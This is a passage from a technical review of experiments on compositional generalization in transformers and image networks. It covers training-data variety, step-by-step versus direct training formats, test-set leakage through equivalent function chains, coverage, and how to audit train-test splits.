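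They gave the model 64 attempts at each of 500 unseen two-step tasks, and counted a task as solved if any attempt was correct:

| Two-step training programs | Grid pairs chosen to rule out shortcuts | Grid pairs chosen without this check |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Reducible to one step | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The 18.3% average excludes one of seven runs, in which training failed. Including that run lowers it to 16.4%. Either way, 100 examples had no effect if the model could solve them without combining operations. A designer of a synthetic testbed who counts only the operations in each program can easily overestimate how many examples require composition, because many may have a one-step shortcut.

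### Variety, quantity or scale

Some of the best evidence that variety helps comes from *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026), which uses COGS, a benchmark in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. In training, a noun with a prepositional phrase, such as "the cup on the shelf", appears only as an object, but in the test it appears as the subject.

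Earlier researchers had taken the near-total failure of transformers on this test as a sign that they are bad at handling new sentence structures. Moisio and colleagues suspected that the networks had seen too few kinds of noun phrase to learn that all of them can go in the same places. They therefore added other kinds to the training data, while keeping prepositional phrases out of the subject position:

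| Training data (each row keeps the additions above it) | Accuracy on the withheld structure |
|---|---|
| Original kinds of sentence, with 60% more examples | 1.7% |
| Participle phrases in subjects ("a dog eating a bone") | 6.2% |
| Participle phrases in objects too | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| Plural nouns | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
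| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The first row controls for the number of training sentences. Without the extra 60%, accuracy was 2.1%, so adding more sentences of the same kind made no real difference. The verb tenses are a second control, because they add variety without adding new kinds of noun phrase. They produced a small gain compared with the variation between runs. Runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points in the relative-clause row, so the exact size of each step means little, but the overall rise is far too big to be noise.

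Moisio and colleagues then made 120 variants of SCAN, the test with commands such as "jump twice", nearly all of about the same size. The variants differed in how many verbs, verb-phrase patterns and larger patterns that rearrange three verb phrases they had. Networks had to generalize to one withheld item of each kind. Accuracy was between 0% and 3% when training included few similar items, and reached 60% to 90% when it included many. The withheld verb was "jump", and the original SCAN has only three other verbs that behave like it. The well-known failure of networks to generalize to "jump" therefore seems to be due in large part to SCAN's tiny vocabulary.

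Adding the wrong kind of variety can lower accuracy. With 90 extra verbs in the training data, accuracy on "jump" was 93%, but adding 90 verb-phrase patterns as well lowered it to 76%. When the size of the training set is fixed, each new pattern leaves fewer examples of everything else. On SLOG, a harder set of tests for new sentence structures, more variety and a cleaner output format together raised average accuracy only from 27.7% to 47.7%.

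The results for images are less clear. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image classifiers to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape. Even with four times as many pictures, accuracy was 60 to 80 percentage points lower on unseen combinations than on ones seen in training. They present this as evidence that more pictures do not help, but the result was almost inevitable because each value of one property appeared with exactly one value of the other. If every red object was a square, for example, the data could not show whether a label meant "red" or "square".

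When Uselis and colleagues trained classifiers on 25% to 75% of the combinations, accuracy on the rest was about 60% to 80%. It passed 90% on most of the datasets only when training covered more than three quarters of the combinations. These figures may be too high, because the team used the test combinations to pick the best checkpoint.

The classifier needs 75% of the combinations, while the transformer needs only 3% of the chains. One likely reason is that the transformer receives a separate symbol for every function, while the classifier has to learn from pixels what counts as a colour or a shape. A theorem by Uselis and colleagues fits this explanation. It shows that if a classifier represents a red square simply as a "red" part plus a "square" part, and these parts are sufficiently distinct, two combinations per value are enough to identify all the rest. On this account, the classifier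 needs most of the variety in its training data to learn to separate the properties.

The percentage of combinations used in training can also mislead, because a third of a large set offers more variety than a third of a small one. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a simulated robot learned commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, always training on one third of the possible commands. It succeeded on 85.1% of the unseen commands when it trained on 60 out of 180, but on only 29% when it trained on 16 out of 48.

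Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks did better on unseen tasks, as long as training covered enough tasks. This is a little surprising, since a larger network also has more room to memorize. They prove that a network can represent the compositional solution using a number of neurons that grows linearly with the number of modules, while a network that memorizes every combination needs exponentially more. Their experiments suggest that training often finds this compact solution. The networks saw fresh inputs throughout training, so a shortage of examples did not limit their performance.

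Ma and Anand's results allow a rough comparison of model size with training data. With 100 irreducible two-step programs, models of 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters solved 17.0%, 18.3% and 25.4% of the unseen tasks. With 250 programs, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 29.6%, more than the 32-billion-parameter model did with 100. The figures for the smallest and largest models come from single runs. Without carefully chosen two-step programs, no model solved more than 2.2%. Adding programs increased both the number of examples and their variety, so this experiment can't separate the two effects.

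### Rare concepts and the case for imperfect filtering

The experiments above mostly vary which combinations appear at all. Okawa and colleagues also varied how often one of them appears. They raised the number of large blue circles in the training set from 0 to 300 and found that the network quickly learned to change colour once it had about 10 of them. When they did the same with large red triangles, which teach the network to change shape, it needed distinctly more images to learn the ability. In both cases, the network needed more of these images for unseen classes than for the training classes.

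Developers often try to stop an image generator from producing harmful pictures by removing such pictures from its training data, but no filter catches everything in a huge dataset. Okawa and colleagues argue that if a network learns a concept only above some critical frequency, it may be enough to keep harmful material below that frequency.

The main difficulty is that the experiment doesn't show whether the threshold is a number of images or a share of the dataset. If it's a share, ten images out of the usual 5,000 is 0.2%, and a filter could plausibly get a harmful concept below that share of a web-scale dataset. But if the threshold is ten images whatever the dataset's size, filtering won't work, because a filter that removes 99.99% of a million harmful pictures still leaves a hundred. Repeating the experiment with training sets of several sizes would settle this for the toy network.

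The threshold may also depend on how long training lasts. Okawa and colleagues report that networks need many more training steps to combine rare concepts than common ones, so a concept that seems safely below the threshold at one point in training might emerge later. A developer who tests only with ordinary prompts could also miss an ability that altered prompts would draw out.

Composition is a more serious problem for this kind of filtering. If a developer removes every picture of a gun in a classroom, the dataset still contains guns and classrooms, and a network that can combine them doesn't need to have seen them together. The parity experiment directly tests such a filter. Abedsoltan and colleagues removed every task that combined bits 4 and 6 from the training data, and the network still scored 96.2% on those tasks.

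Removing a part from the role in which it is needed worked much better. Accuracy fell to chance when bit 5 never appeared in second place. In practice, this would mean removing guns altogether, or at least every picture of a gun in an ordinary indoor scene, and losing any legitimate uses of those pictures. The protection might still not last if others can fine-tune the model. Ma and Anand needed only 550 examples, 100 of them two-step programs, to give a model a composed ability it had lacked.

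## Training on intermediate steps or on final answers only

Ramesh and colleagues found that a network trained in the step-by-step format needed only about 100 of the 3,125 in-order chains to generalize to the rest. A network trained in the direct format, which gives only the final answer, did not generalize to the rest even with 2,000 chains (64% of the total). The functions, network design and number of training sequences were the same in both cases.

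### Where the direct format fails and where it works

Ramesh and colleagues also tested the direct format on shorter chains of two bijections, with 25 choices for each position and therefore 625 possible pairs. A network trained on 500 of these pairs failed on the other 125.

A lack of information can't explain this failure. Every bijection has an inverse, so three known pairs can determine a fourth:

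G₂ ∘ F₁ = (G₂ ∘ F₂) ∘ (G₁ ∘ F₂)⁻¹ ∘ (G₁ ∘ F₁)

Here, F₁ and F₂ belong to the first position, and G₁ and G₂ to the second. On the right-hand side, G₁ and F₂ cancel, which leaves F₁ followed by G₂. With 80% of the pairs in training, there are roughly 300 ways to work out each missing pair like this.

The direct format did work when Ramesh and colleagues combined 25 bijections with 25 permutations. Training on 250 of the 625 pairs was enough for the network to compute all of them. They speculate that this worked because the two functions act on separate features of the input, with the bijection changing a token's value and the permutation changing its position.

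This may be right partly because the two operations in such a pair give the same result in either order. For example, replacing every 4 with a 7 and then reversing the string gives the same output as reversing it first and then replacing the 4s. The network can therefore separately compute where each token comes from and what it becomes, without computing an intermediate string. Colour and size in the image experiments are similar, and those networks also learn from finished pictures alone.

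Ramesh and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. Pairs of permutations would be a good test because both functions would act on the same feature, so the direct format should fail again if the explanation is right. Pruthi and colleagues attribute many of the direct format's other successes to chains in the test set that compute the same function as a chain in the training set.

### Why a single pass may need several copies of a function

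Ramesh and colleagues' main explanation for the gap between the formats concerns the order of a transformer's layers. Suppose a network has to apply F and then G, and must give the answer immediately:

1. The network has a single pass from its first layer to its last in which to do all the work.
2. G needs the result of F as its input, so the layers that compute G must come after those that compute F.
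3. To apply G and then F, the network needs F to come after G.
4. With one copy of each function, the network can handle only one of these orders. It needs a second copy of F or G at another depth to handle both.

In the step-by-step format, the network outputs the result of F and then begins a new pass with that result as part of its input, so it can use the same copy of G in any position.

A direct network also has to learn the copies separately, so it should need more varied data. Ramesh and colleagues estimate how much more with what they call a "highly simplified" model. They assume that a step-by-step network learns a function once it has appeared anywhere in a training chain, while a direct network has to see the function in every position. The direct format then needs about L times as many chains, where L is the chain length. For 20 functions that can go anywhere in a chain of five,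 the estimate is roughly 14 random chains in the step-by-step format and 100 in the direct format.

But neither the depth argument nor this estimate can explain the failure with 2,000 chains. Each function in that experiment had one fixed position, so the network needed only one copy of it, at one depth. The depth argument is a reason to expect trouble with out-of-order chains, but the network failed even on in-order ones.

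A recurrent-depth transformer could remove the need for copies. It runs the same layers several times in a single pass, so a function stored once could act at several stages. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) tests this design on chains of facts, including chains longer than those in training.

### Why training can miss a solution that exists

Ramesh and colleagues prove that a three-layer transformer can apply any three functions in the direct format. Their proof gives explicit weights for a simplified transformer whose input has a single data token. In the first layer, attention copies the symbol for the first function to the position of the data token. The feed-forward sublayer then looks up the result and replaces the data token with it. The second and third layers do the same for the other two functions, and each layer contains the lookup tables for every function.

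In the step-by-step format, one such layer is enough, because the network can reuse it at each step. Consistent with this, a one-layer transformer in the experiments learned to compose five bijections step by step, while the direct format needed at least two or three layers even for the bijection-permutation pairs.

They also conjecture that the number of layers in a direct network has to grow in proportion to the length of the chain, unless the network is extremely wide. This may be too pessimistic, because Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* that log₂ k + 1 layers are enough for a related task. The task alternates k permutations given in the prompt with k hidden ones that the network has to learn. The network can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so four layers are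 enough when k = 8.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them from a random start, because other weights can fit the training data equally well. In the direct format, a network can treat each of the 2,000 chains as a separate lookup table with ten entries, or 20,000 entries in all. Ramesh and colleagues' transformer has about 2 million weights, more than enough to memorize them. The compositional solution needs only 200 entries, but the training data never include intermediate results, so the network has to infer the functions from their combined effects.

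Wang and colleagues prove that this kind of inference can be extremely hard. In their task, the final answer looks random unless a learner takes every step into account at once, so gradient descent has little partial progress to build on. They show that either the number of examples or the amount of computation must grow exponentially with k for any method that learns from approximate averages over the data, which is a standard model of gradient descent.

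This difficulty disappears if the training data also include easier tasks. Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent can learn the k-step task efficiently from a mix of tasks with one, two, four and so on up to k steps, whether they are presented in order of difficulty or shuffled together. These examples give only final answers, so adding easier tasks is an alternative to writing out the intermediate steps.

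Ramesh and colleagues' 2,000 chains contained few easy examples, since only 21 of the 3,125 in-order chains have at most one active function. Adding many more single-function examples to the direct format would be a useful control. Chain length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the network also failed on chains of two bijections.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, provide a case where direct training works, at a high price. They trained a small GPT-2 model on invented facts about 500 people and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The training data included every individual fact, but the answers to the questions had no intermediate steps. The table shows the smallest training set they tried that gave more than 80% accuracy on new questions:

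| Facts to chain | Training questions | Share of all possible questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100% |

Each additional fact required about ten times as many questions. With half as many questions as the table shows, accuracy was only 4.9% for three facts and 6.3% for four.

To find the cause, Yao and colleagues restricted the first two relations in the four-fact questions to one option each, instead of 20. The model then needed only 20,000 questions, although it still had to chain four facts. The need for extra data therefore comes mainly from the number of possible chains of relations. Introducing easier questions first reduced this need considerably but did not eliminate it.

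A factor of L would mean a much gentler increase, so Ramesh and colleagues' estimate looks far too optimistic for this task. Yao and colleagues' test was also easier than testing on new chains of functions, because they withheld individual questions at random and the model had usually seen the same chain of relations applied to other people.

### Finding a path through a graph

The function chains specify which steps the network should take. Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, studied a task in which the network has to find the steps itself. They built a graph of 200 points with one-way links and trained two-layer transformers to determine whether a path leads from a given start to a given goal. They used two training formats, one with a path followed by the answer and one with only the answer.

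The prompt doesn't include the graph, so the transformer has to learn it during training. Khona and colleagues put every link into the training data, then added all the paths between 20% of the connected pairs of points, along with an equal number of unconnected pairs. They tested the transformers on pairs that were not in the training data.

Transformers that wrote out a path judged the new pairs more accurately than those that gave only a final answer. The advantage was larger in a layered graph than in a graph with links placed at random. The layered graph has ten layers of 20 points, with links only from one layer to the next, so its points tend to be farther apart.

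To study the effect of distance, Khona and colleagues limited the length of the training paths in the layered graph and tested only on pairs that were farther apart. Writing out the path helped more when the limit was lower. They suggest this is because the transformer has to stitch short paths together.

For example, suppose the training data contain a path from A to C and another from C to E, but none from A to E. A transformer that writes out its path can go from A to C and then from C to E, both of which appeared in training, while one that answers immediately has to join the two paths within a single forward pass.

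The advantage shrank when Khona and colleagues added more links, which create shorter routes and reduce the need for stitching. It persisted when they replaced up to 20% of the training tokens with random ones.

Khona and colleagues then examined a simpler transformer, with one attention layer and no feed-forward sublayer, to see how it chose each step. Its choice depended almost entirely on the current point and the goal. They could imitate it by adding the internal vectors for these two points and picking the point whose vector best matched the sum. This rule succeeded on 99.8% of 500 new pairs, compared with 99.6% for the transformer.

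Points closer to the goal tended to match better, so the transformer was roughly choosing the link that brought it nearest to the goal. The same rule works at every step, which helps explain how a transformer can follow a path longer than those in its training data. It also explains why the transformers tended to take shorter paths.

However, writing out steps does not guarantee success on longer problems. In another experiment, the prompt contained example paths showing how several smaller graphs were connected, and the transformer had to cross these graphs in sequence. It could follow new sequences up to the greatest length in the training data, but failed on longer ones.

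The main comparison also has a weakness, because it scores only the final answer on whether the points are connected. A transformer could write down a link that doesn't exist, reach the goal anyway and get full credit. Khona and colleagues measured these false links separately and found that the network learned to avoid them before it learned to reach the goal reliably.

### When hiding the steps helps

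Hiding intermediate results raised the accuracy of world models from almost zero to 96% in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026). A world model is a network that predicts which state will follow from an action. Detkov and Thomson trained theirs on artificial worlds with 1,024 states, where each action leads from any state to exactly one state.

Each world follows a rule that isn't stated in the training data. In one world, for example, "left" and "right" undo each other, so if "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, "right" leads from state 1 to state 2. Detkov and Thomson withheld 10% of one action's transitions and tested whether the network could infer them from the rule and the remaining data.

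The researchers compared two ways of training on the same paths. For example, one path starts in state 2, goes left to state 1 and goes left again to state 0. Both methods train the network to predict state 1 and state 0. With next-state training, the network sees state 1 before it predicts state 0, whereas with compositional training it sees only the starting state and the two actions.

When paths have a single action, the two methods are identical and the network fails on the withheld transitions. In the left-right world, lengthening the paths from one action to two raised the accuracy of compositional training by 98 points. Next-state training stayed at chance, even with a wider network, eight times as many states and twice as much training.

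Compositional training averaged 96% across four network designs and three rules, while next-state training averaged less than 1% on the same worlds. The three rules were that two actions undo each other, that two actions give the same result in either order, and that one action is equivalent to two others in sequence.

Detkov and Thomson explain the difference with a simple linear model that represents each state s by a vector xₛ and each action a by a matrix Mₐ. The model computes its prediction from U Mₐ xₛ, where U is another matrix. Next-state training fits only these one-step predictions, so the vector the model produces when it predicts state 1 need not resemble the vector it takes as input when it starts from state 1.

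Compositional training encourages the two vectors to match, because the result of the first action has to serve as the input to the second:

Mₐ xₛ ≈ x₍ₐ₍ₛ₎₎

where a(s) is the state that action a leads to from s. In the left-right world, the training data contain many trips that go left and then right and end where they started. If the vectors match exactly and these trips cover enough states, the two matrices must cancel out, so M_right M_left = I, where I is the matrix that changes nothing. The model can then apply this relation to every state, including those with a withheld transition. In trained linear models, both equations held approximately after compositional training but not after next-state training.

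This result is compatible with those of Ramesh and colleagues and Khona and colleagues, because the experiments test different abilities. Ramesh and colleagues include every entry of every lookup table in the training data, then test whether the network can apply known functions in a new chain. Khona and colleagues likewise include every link. Detkov and Thomson remove some of the entries and test whether the network can infer a single missing step. Showing the intermediate results breaks a path into separate lookups. This helps the network learn functions it will reuse one at a time, but gives it little need to learn how the functions are related.

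Another difference is that the direct format omits intermediate results altogether, while compositional training removes them from the input but still uses them as prediction targets. Detkov and Thomson did not test their networks on new sequences of actions, so their result is no reason to expect that hiding the steps would help with Ramesh and colleagues' chains.

Compositional training failed on one kind of rule, in which repeating an action a fixed number of times leads back to the start. Detkov and Thomson tried cycles of three, four and five steps with paths of up to eight actions, so some training paths contained an entire cycle. Accuracy on the withheld transitions stayed at chance. Training ten times as long on a four-step cycle did not help.

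They trace this failure to the other action in the world. If the last step of a cycle is withheld, training never shows the repeated action starting from that step's first state or ending in its second. Only the other action provides examples of starting and ending in those states, and in the original worlds it was an arbitrary shuffle of the states that didn't fit the same representation. When they replaced it with an action that changes nothing, a transformer recovered 99.3% of the withheld steps. Cycles were also learnable in scans of real homes, where four quarter turns return the viewer to the original direction. There, compositional training recovered 46% of the withheld turns from images and all of them from state labels.

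Detkov and Thomson found a similar effect in language models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on invented family histories. Some articles named the person in the middle, as in "Charity's mother was Sophie, whose father was Andrew". Others left her out of that sentence, as in "Charity's mother's father was Andrew". The models were then asked to name maternal grandfathers and other grandparents whom the articles had not identified as grandparents. Models trained on the wording that left out the middle person answered 73% to 90% of the questions correctly, compared with fewer than 1% for models trained on the wording that named her.

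The second wording nearly gives the answer, since the model only has to learn that a mother's father is a maternal grandfather. In a similar artificial world, removing such near-answers from the training data reduced the accuracy of compositional training from 92% to 50%. Some real inference remained, but the language-model scores probably overstate how much.

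## Checking that the test combinations are really new

A network can pass a test on unseen function chains without combining anything. Suppose the training data include the chain "reverse the string, then do nothing". The chain "do nothing, then reverse the string" may be absent from training, but it computes the same function, so the network can rely on what it has already learned. Pruthi and colleagues therefore argue that experimenters should count a test chain as new only if no training chain turns the same inputs into the same outputs, however the chains are written.

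### Different chains, same function

Two chains F and F′ have composition equivalence over a set of inputs S if F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S. All the chains equivalent to F form its equivalence class. For a given split between training and test, the proportion of shared equivalence is

δ = (test chains with an equivalent chain in training) / (all test chains)

If δ is 0, every test chain computes a new function. If δ is 1, none does.

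The set S matters because many chains give the same output on only some inputs. For example, suppose sort puts letters in alphabetical order, mode reduces a string to its most frequent letter, and filter keeps only the vowels. The chains "filter, mode, sort" and "mode, sort, filter" both turn "banana" into "a", and they give the same output whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel. But the first chain turns "pepper" into "e", while the second turns it into an empty string.

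Identity functions cause the simplest leak from the test set into training. A chain with six active functions and one identity can be written in seven equivalent ways, because the identity can go in any of seven places. If an experimenter randomly puts 80% of all written chains into the training set, it will contain, on average, about five of the other six versions of each such test chain. The chance that it contains none of them is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000.

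DBCA, an older way of rating splits, does not detect this. It gives a high rating to splits in which the parts are about equally common in training and test but their combinations differ. As Moisio and colleagues point out, DBCA uses only the inputs or only the outputs, never the mapping between them. A split could therefore get a high rating even if every test chain had an equivalent in training.

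### What happens when the equivalents are removed

Pruthi and colleagues compared two sets of six functions. One consisted of random bijections on the 26 letters, like the lookup tables in earlier experiments. They ran these chains on 1,000 random strings and found no two that computed the same function. The other set consisted of sort, mode, filter and three more string functions:

- Shift replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet, and z with a.
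- Concatenate joins two strings.
- Union joins two strings and drops repeated letters.

The string functions overlap in many ways. For example, shift and sort give the same result in either order unless the string contains a z. For random strings of six different letters, the two orders agree 77% of the time.

The chains had two to six active functions, with no function used twice, so there were 30 possible chains of length two and 720 of length six. Pruthi and colleagues trained small three-layer GPT-style transformers on a random 80% of the chains of one length and tested them on the other 20%. An answer counted only if the whole output was correct, and they averaged the scores over five random seeds.

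On bijections without identities, networks trained in the direct format scored zero at every length. They had learned the training chains, reaching 90% to 100% accuracy when those chains were given new inputs. More examples of each chain did not help, and a 12-layer network showed the same pattern.

Pruthi and colleagues then padded every chain to seven places with identity functions. With the same bijections, networks trained in the direct format became nearly perfect. They also did well on the string functions without padding, especially on chains of four to six functions. Networks trained in the step-by-step format were nearly perfect in all of these conditions.

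With padding, a network had to see four or five of the seven ways of writing a chain before it could handle the others. Networks with absolute position encoding, which gives each place in the sequence its own learned vector, mostly failed when the identity function came first, so they had not fully learned to ignore a function that does nothing.

### How similar is too similar

Nobody knows the equivalence classes of the string functions in advance, so Pruthi and colleagues estimated them. They ran each chain on 1,000 inputs and linked any two chains that gave the same output on at least 1% of the inputs. Chains linked directly or through other chains formed a class. The 720 chains of length six fell into 14 classes.

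They then made one split in which training and test shared no classes and others in which they swapped chains between the two sides to increase the sharing. Repeating this with stricter definitions of equivalence gave very different results for the direct format:

| Agreement needed to link two chains | Accuracy with no shared classes | Accuracy with all classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0.04 | 0.70 |
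| 25% | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| 75% | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.84 | 0.91 |

A high threshold misses leaks because it treats two chains as different unless they agree on almost every input. At 95%, "shift, sort" and "sort, shift" would have no direct link, so one could be in training and the other in the test. A network that learned the first and gave the same answers for the second would be right 77% of the time. An experimenter using that threshold would report 84% accuracy on supposedly new functions, although accuracy on properly separated functions is 4%.

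Partial sharing helped less than one might expect. In another set of results at the 1% threshold, accuracy was 10% when half of the test chains had equivalents in training, 45% when 70% did, and 78% when all did. Some classes had only four to six members, which may be too few to learn from. Pruthi and colleagues also saw accuracy rise with sharing when they fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a pretrained 1-billion-parameter language model.

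The 4% figure may exaggerate the effect of equivalence, though, because chains in the same class tend to end in the same functions. For example, one class usually ended in union followed by concatenate. Keeping a whole class out of training therefore also removes many examples of a particular ending, which alone can lower accuracy. The zero on bijections is cleaner evidence because that split was random.

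### Positions and neighbours

The effect of missing endings is a case of poor module coverage. Pruthi and colleagues use this term for how well the positions and neighbours of each function in training match those in the test. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

The position-wise divergence compares how often each function appears at a given position in the test (P) and in training (Q), then averages over positions. The pair-wise divergence does the same for pairs of neighbouring functions. Both are zero when these frequencies match, and they grow when placements that are rare in training are common in the test.

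For example, suppose every training chain has six active functions and one identity, while every test chain has three active functions and four identities. At any position, the probability of the identity is 1/7 in training and 4/7 in the test. The probability of each other function falls from 1/7 to 1/14. The position-wise divergence is 4/7 × log 4 + 6 × 1/14 × log ½, or about 0.50.

The pair-wise divergence in this example is infinite because two identities in a row never occur in training. Experimenters should list such missing pairs separately or add a small constant to each count.

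This kind of mismatch probably explains why step-by-step networks did well only when the chain length (the number of active functions) was close to the length they had trained on, even though they had learned every function and wrote out every step. Direct networks failed at every new length with bijections, but with string functions they had some success at nearby lengths, where equivalent chains still existed.

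Pruthi and colleagues also varied coverage directly by making half of the functions at each position more common in training and the other half more common in the test, by a factor of up to 220. In both formats, accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew. The mismatch reduced accuracy more with absolute position encoding than with an encoding of the relative distance between tokens. A mismatch in how often functions appeared next to each other did less harm with bijections, where accuracy dropped only when some pairs were absent from training.

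With this sampling method, a strong bias also leaves fewer distinct chains to train on (50 instead of 360 in the extreme case). Pruthi and colleagues therefore trained other networks on equally few chains without the bias. Having fewer distinct chains explained part of the drop in accuracy with string functions, but nearly all of the drop with bijections came from coverage.

The results fit those of Abedsoltan and colleagues, whose network could not use bit 5 in second place after seeing it only in first and third. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) also reports that, in small transformers trained on SCAN-like commands, performance on new combinations drops sharply when training coverage falls below a threshold.

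Equivalence can also distort step-by-step scores. On the string functions, networks sometimes wrote wrong intermediate results but still reached the right answer. On the bijections without equivalents, accuracy was the same whether or not the scoring included intermediate results.

### Do earlier successes survive?

Pruthi and colleagues use these findings to reinterpret the direct-format experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, in which a network trained on 2,000 of 3,125 chains of bijections had limited but nonzero accuracy. They say accuracy was likely above zero because the average included the training chains and because identity padding created equivalent chains.

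They are right about the average. Ramesh and colleagues give credit for each correct token, so a network that is perfect on 2,000 chains and guesses on the rest would score about 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.10, or 68%. Pruthi and colleagues give no partial credit, so the same guessing would score about zero in their experiment. Ramesh and colleagues had already called their result a failure, so this affects the size of the number more than how to interpret it.

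The point about identity padding doesn't seem to apply to this experiment. The padding creates no duplicates because each function was tied to one position and couldn't move to make room for an identity. Duplicates exist in the version where all positions share the same functions, but Ramesh and colleagues reported step-by-step results for that version.

Neither explanation accounts for the network's success with pairs of one bijection and one permutation. The network computed all 625 pairs, so the average can't include failures on pairs absent from training. No two pairs are equivalent, either. A permutation doesn't change a string of identical tokens, such as 4 4 4 4 4 4, so the output shows what the bijection does to 4. Two equivalent pairs must therefore have the same bijection, and thus the same permutation.

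Approximate equivalence is not a good explanation either, because two pairs with the same bijection agree on at most 10% of inputs, and pairs with different random bijections rarely agree at all.

Pruthi and colleagues' conclusion that direct models fail on chains that produce new functions is too broad, because the bijection-permutation pairs are a counterexample. Their evidence is strong for chains of random bijections and fairly strong for their string functions.

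### A test on real programs

Programs written by different people for the same problem are natural examples of composition equivalence. Pruthi and colleagues took nine problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, with six programs for each. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to predict a program's output on a given input. They compared training sets of the same size that included four of the six programs for none, five or all nine of the problems.

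Accuracy improved substantially when the training data included other programs for the same problems, but only slightly otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings didn't change this, so the model was not just linking names to answers.

This is suggestive, but solutions to the same problem often have similar code as well as the same behaviour. The model may have benefited from familiar loops and variable names. Fine-tuning it on programs that look similar but compute something else would be a useful control. Pruthi and colleagues also could not control the length or structure of the programs, and they acknowledge that equivalence may not be the only cause. At least one function improved without any leak.

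*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on items equivalent in content to some of a benchmark's questions also raised scores on the benchmark's other questions, but not on related benchmarks. Scores may therefore stay inflated even after the matching questions are removed from a test.

### Coverage within a single task

Some experiments withhold inputs to a fixed task instead of chains of functions. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, provide a way to check these. In their main task, the network sees three tokens and has to predict

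t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

where f₁ and f₂ are random lookup tables. The training data show only the final answer, t.

Suppose f₁ turns both (3, 5) and (8, 1) into 7. The network can learn that these pairs are interchangeable if both appear in training with the same third token and the same answer. Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts and their answers match in every one. An unseen input is in k-coverage if swapping equivalent fragments, one after another, can turn it into a training input. According to the coverage principle, a learner that relies only on such swaps has no basis for answering inputs outside coverage.

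With 50 possible tokens, an eight-layer transformer stayed at the chance level of 2% on inputs that needed a table entry missing from training. This was inevitable, because the table was random and its missing entries couldn't be inferred from the data. The results on covered inputs are more informative. With 5,000 training examples, all the test inputs that used known entries were covered at k = 1, but the network needed about 20,000 examples to get nearly all of them right soon after fitting the training data. It also learned inputs sooner when they had more shared contexts.

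Chang and colleagues prove that, for n tokens, this kind of learner needs on the order of n^(2.5 − 0.5/k) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. They measured an exponent of 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens requires almost five times as much data. The exponent was similar for models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. In a task with three lookups, writing out intermediate results reduced the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76.

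Feeding x₂ directly into the second table as well was a small change, but it made the task much harder. Two pairs with the same intermediate result were now interchangeable only if they also had the same x₂. Under normal training, the network failed to generalize fully, even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible inputs. Writing out the intermediate result helped but did not solve the problem.

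In Chang and colleagues' account, a network generalizes from equivalent fragments, but Pruthi and colleagues treat equivalent chains as a leak that makes the test too easy.

Coverage also doesn't guarantee success. The network of Ramesh and colleagues failed on withheld chains of two bijections in the direct format, although every withheld pair was well inside coverage if one treats the function symbols as input tokens. With 500 of the 625 pairs in training, two fragments that lead to the same intermediate token share about 25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 16 contexts. One likely reason for the failure is that Ramesh and colleagues withheld each pair for all inputs, whereas Chang and colleagues withheld scattered inputs.

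A network can succeed outside coverage without a leak. It can exploit a general property of a function, as Detkov and Thomson's networks did when they inferred missing transitions from a rule, or it can reuse the same operation at several steps. Chang and colleagues used separate random tables to rule out both.

### Auditing a split

An experimenter can check most of this before training a network:

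1. List every function-position combination and every pair of neighbours in the test that never occurs in training. Then compute the two divergences for the rest.
2. Run all the training and test chains on the same 1,000 or more inputs. With only 100 inputs, two chains that agree 1% of the time would show no match in 37% of cases.
3. For each test chain, record its highest agreement with any training chain. Plot accuracy against this number instead of relying on one threshold.
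4. Calculate the score of a simple baseline that answers each test item with the output of the most similar training chain. A network that can't beat this baseline has given no evidence of composition.
5. Test new chain lengths separately, and keep identity padding out of the main test.
6. If the test withholds inputs to a fixed task, compute k-coverage for several values of k and report accuracy at each level.
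7. After training, score the training chains and test chains separately, with and without partial credit. In the step-by-step format, score the intermediate results too.

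## Measuring when a composed ability appears and why it looks sudden

With a fair split, an experimenter can test the network throughout training and record when it first succeeds on each unseen combination. Okawa and colleagues did this for their coloured shapes by repeating the probe test after every epoch (one pass through the training images).

### The order in which the shapes appeared

The network learned the training classes first, then the unseen classes at concept distance 1, and finally small blue triangles, the only class at distance 2. Shapes and sizes were roughly right by epoch 4, but the network strongly favoured red until about epoch 10. Around epoch 20, it began to use blue correctly for the unseen classes at distance 1. It began to do so for small blue triangles only at about epoch 40, and that change was abrupt.

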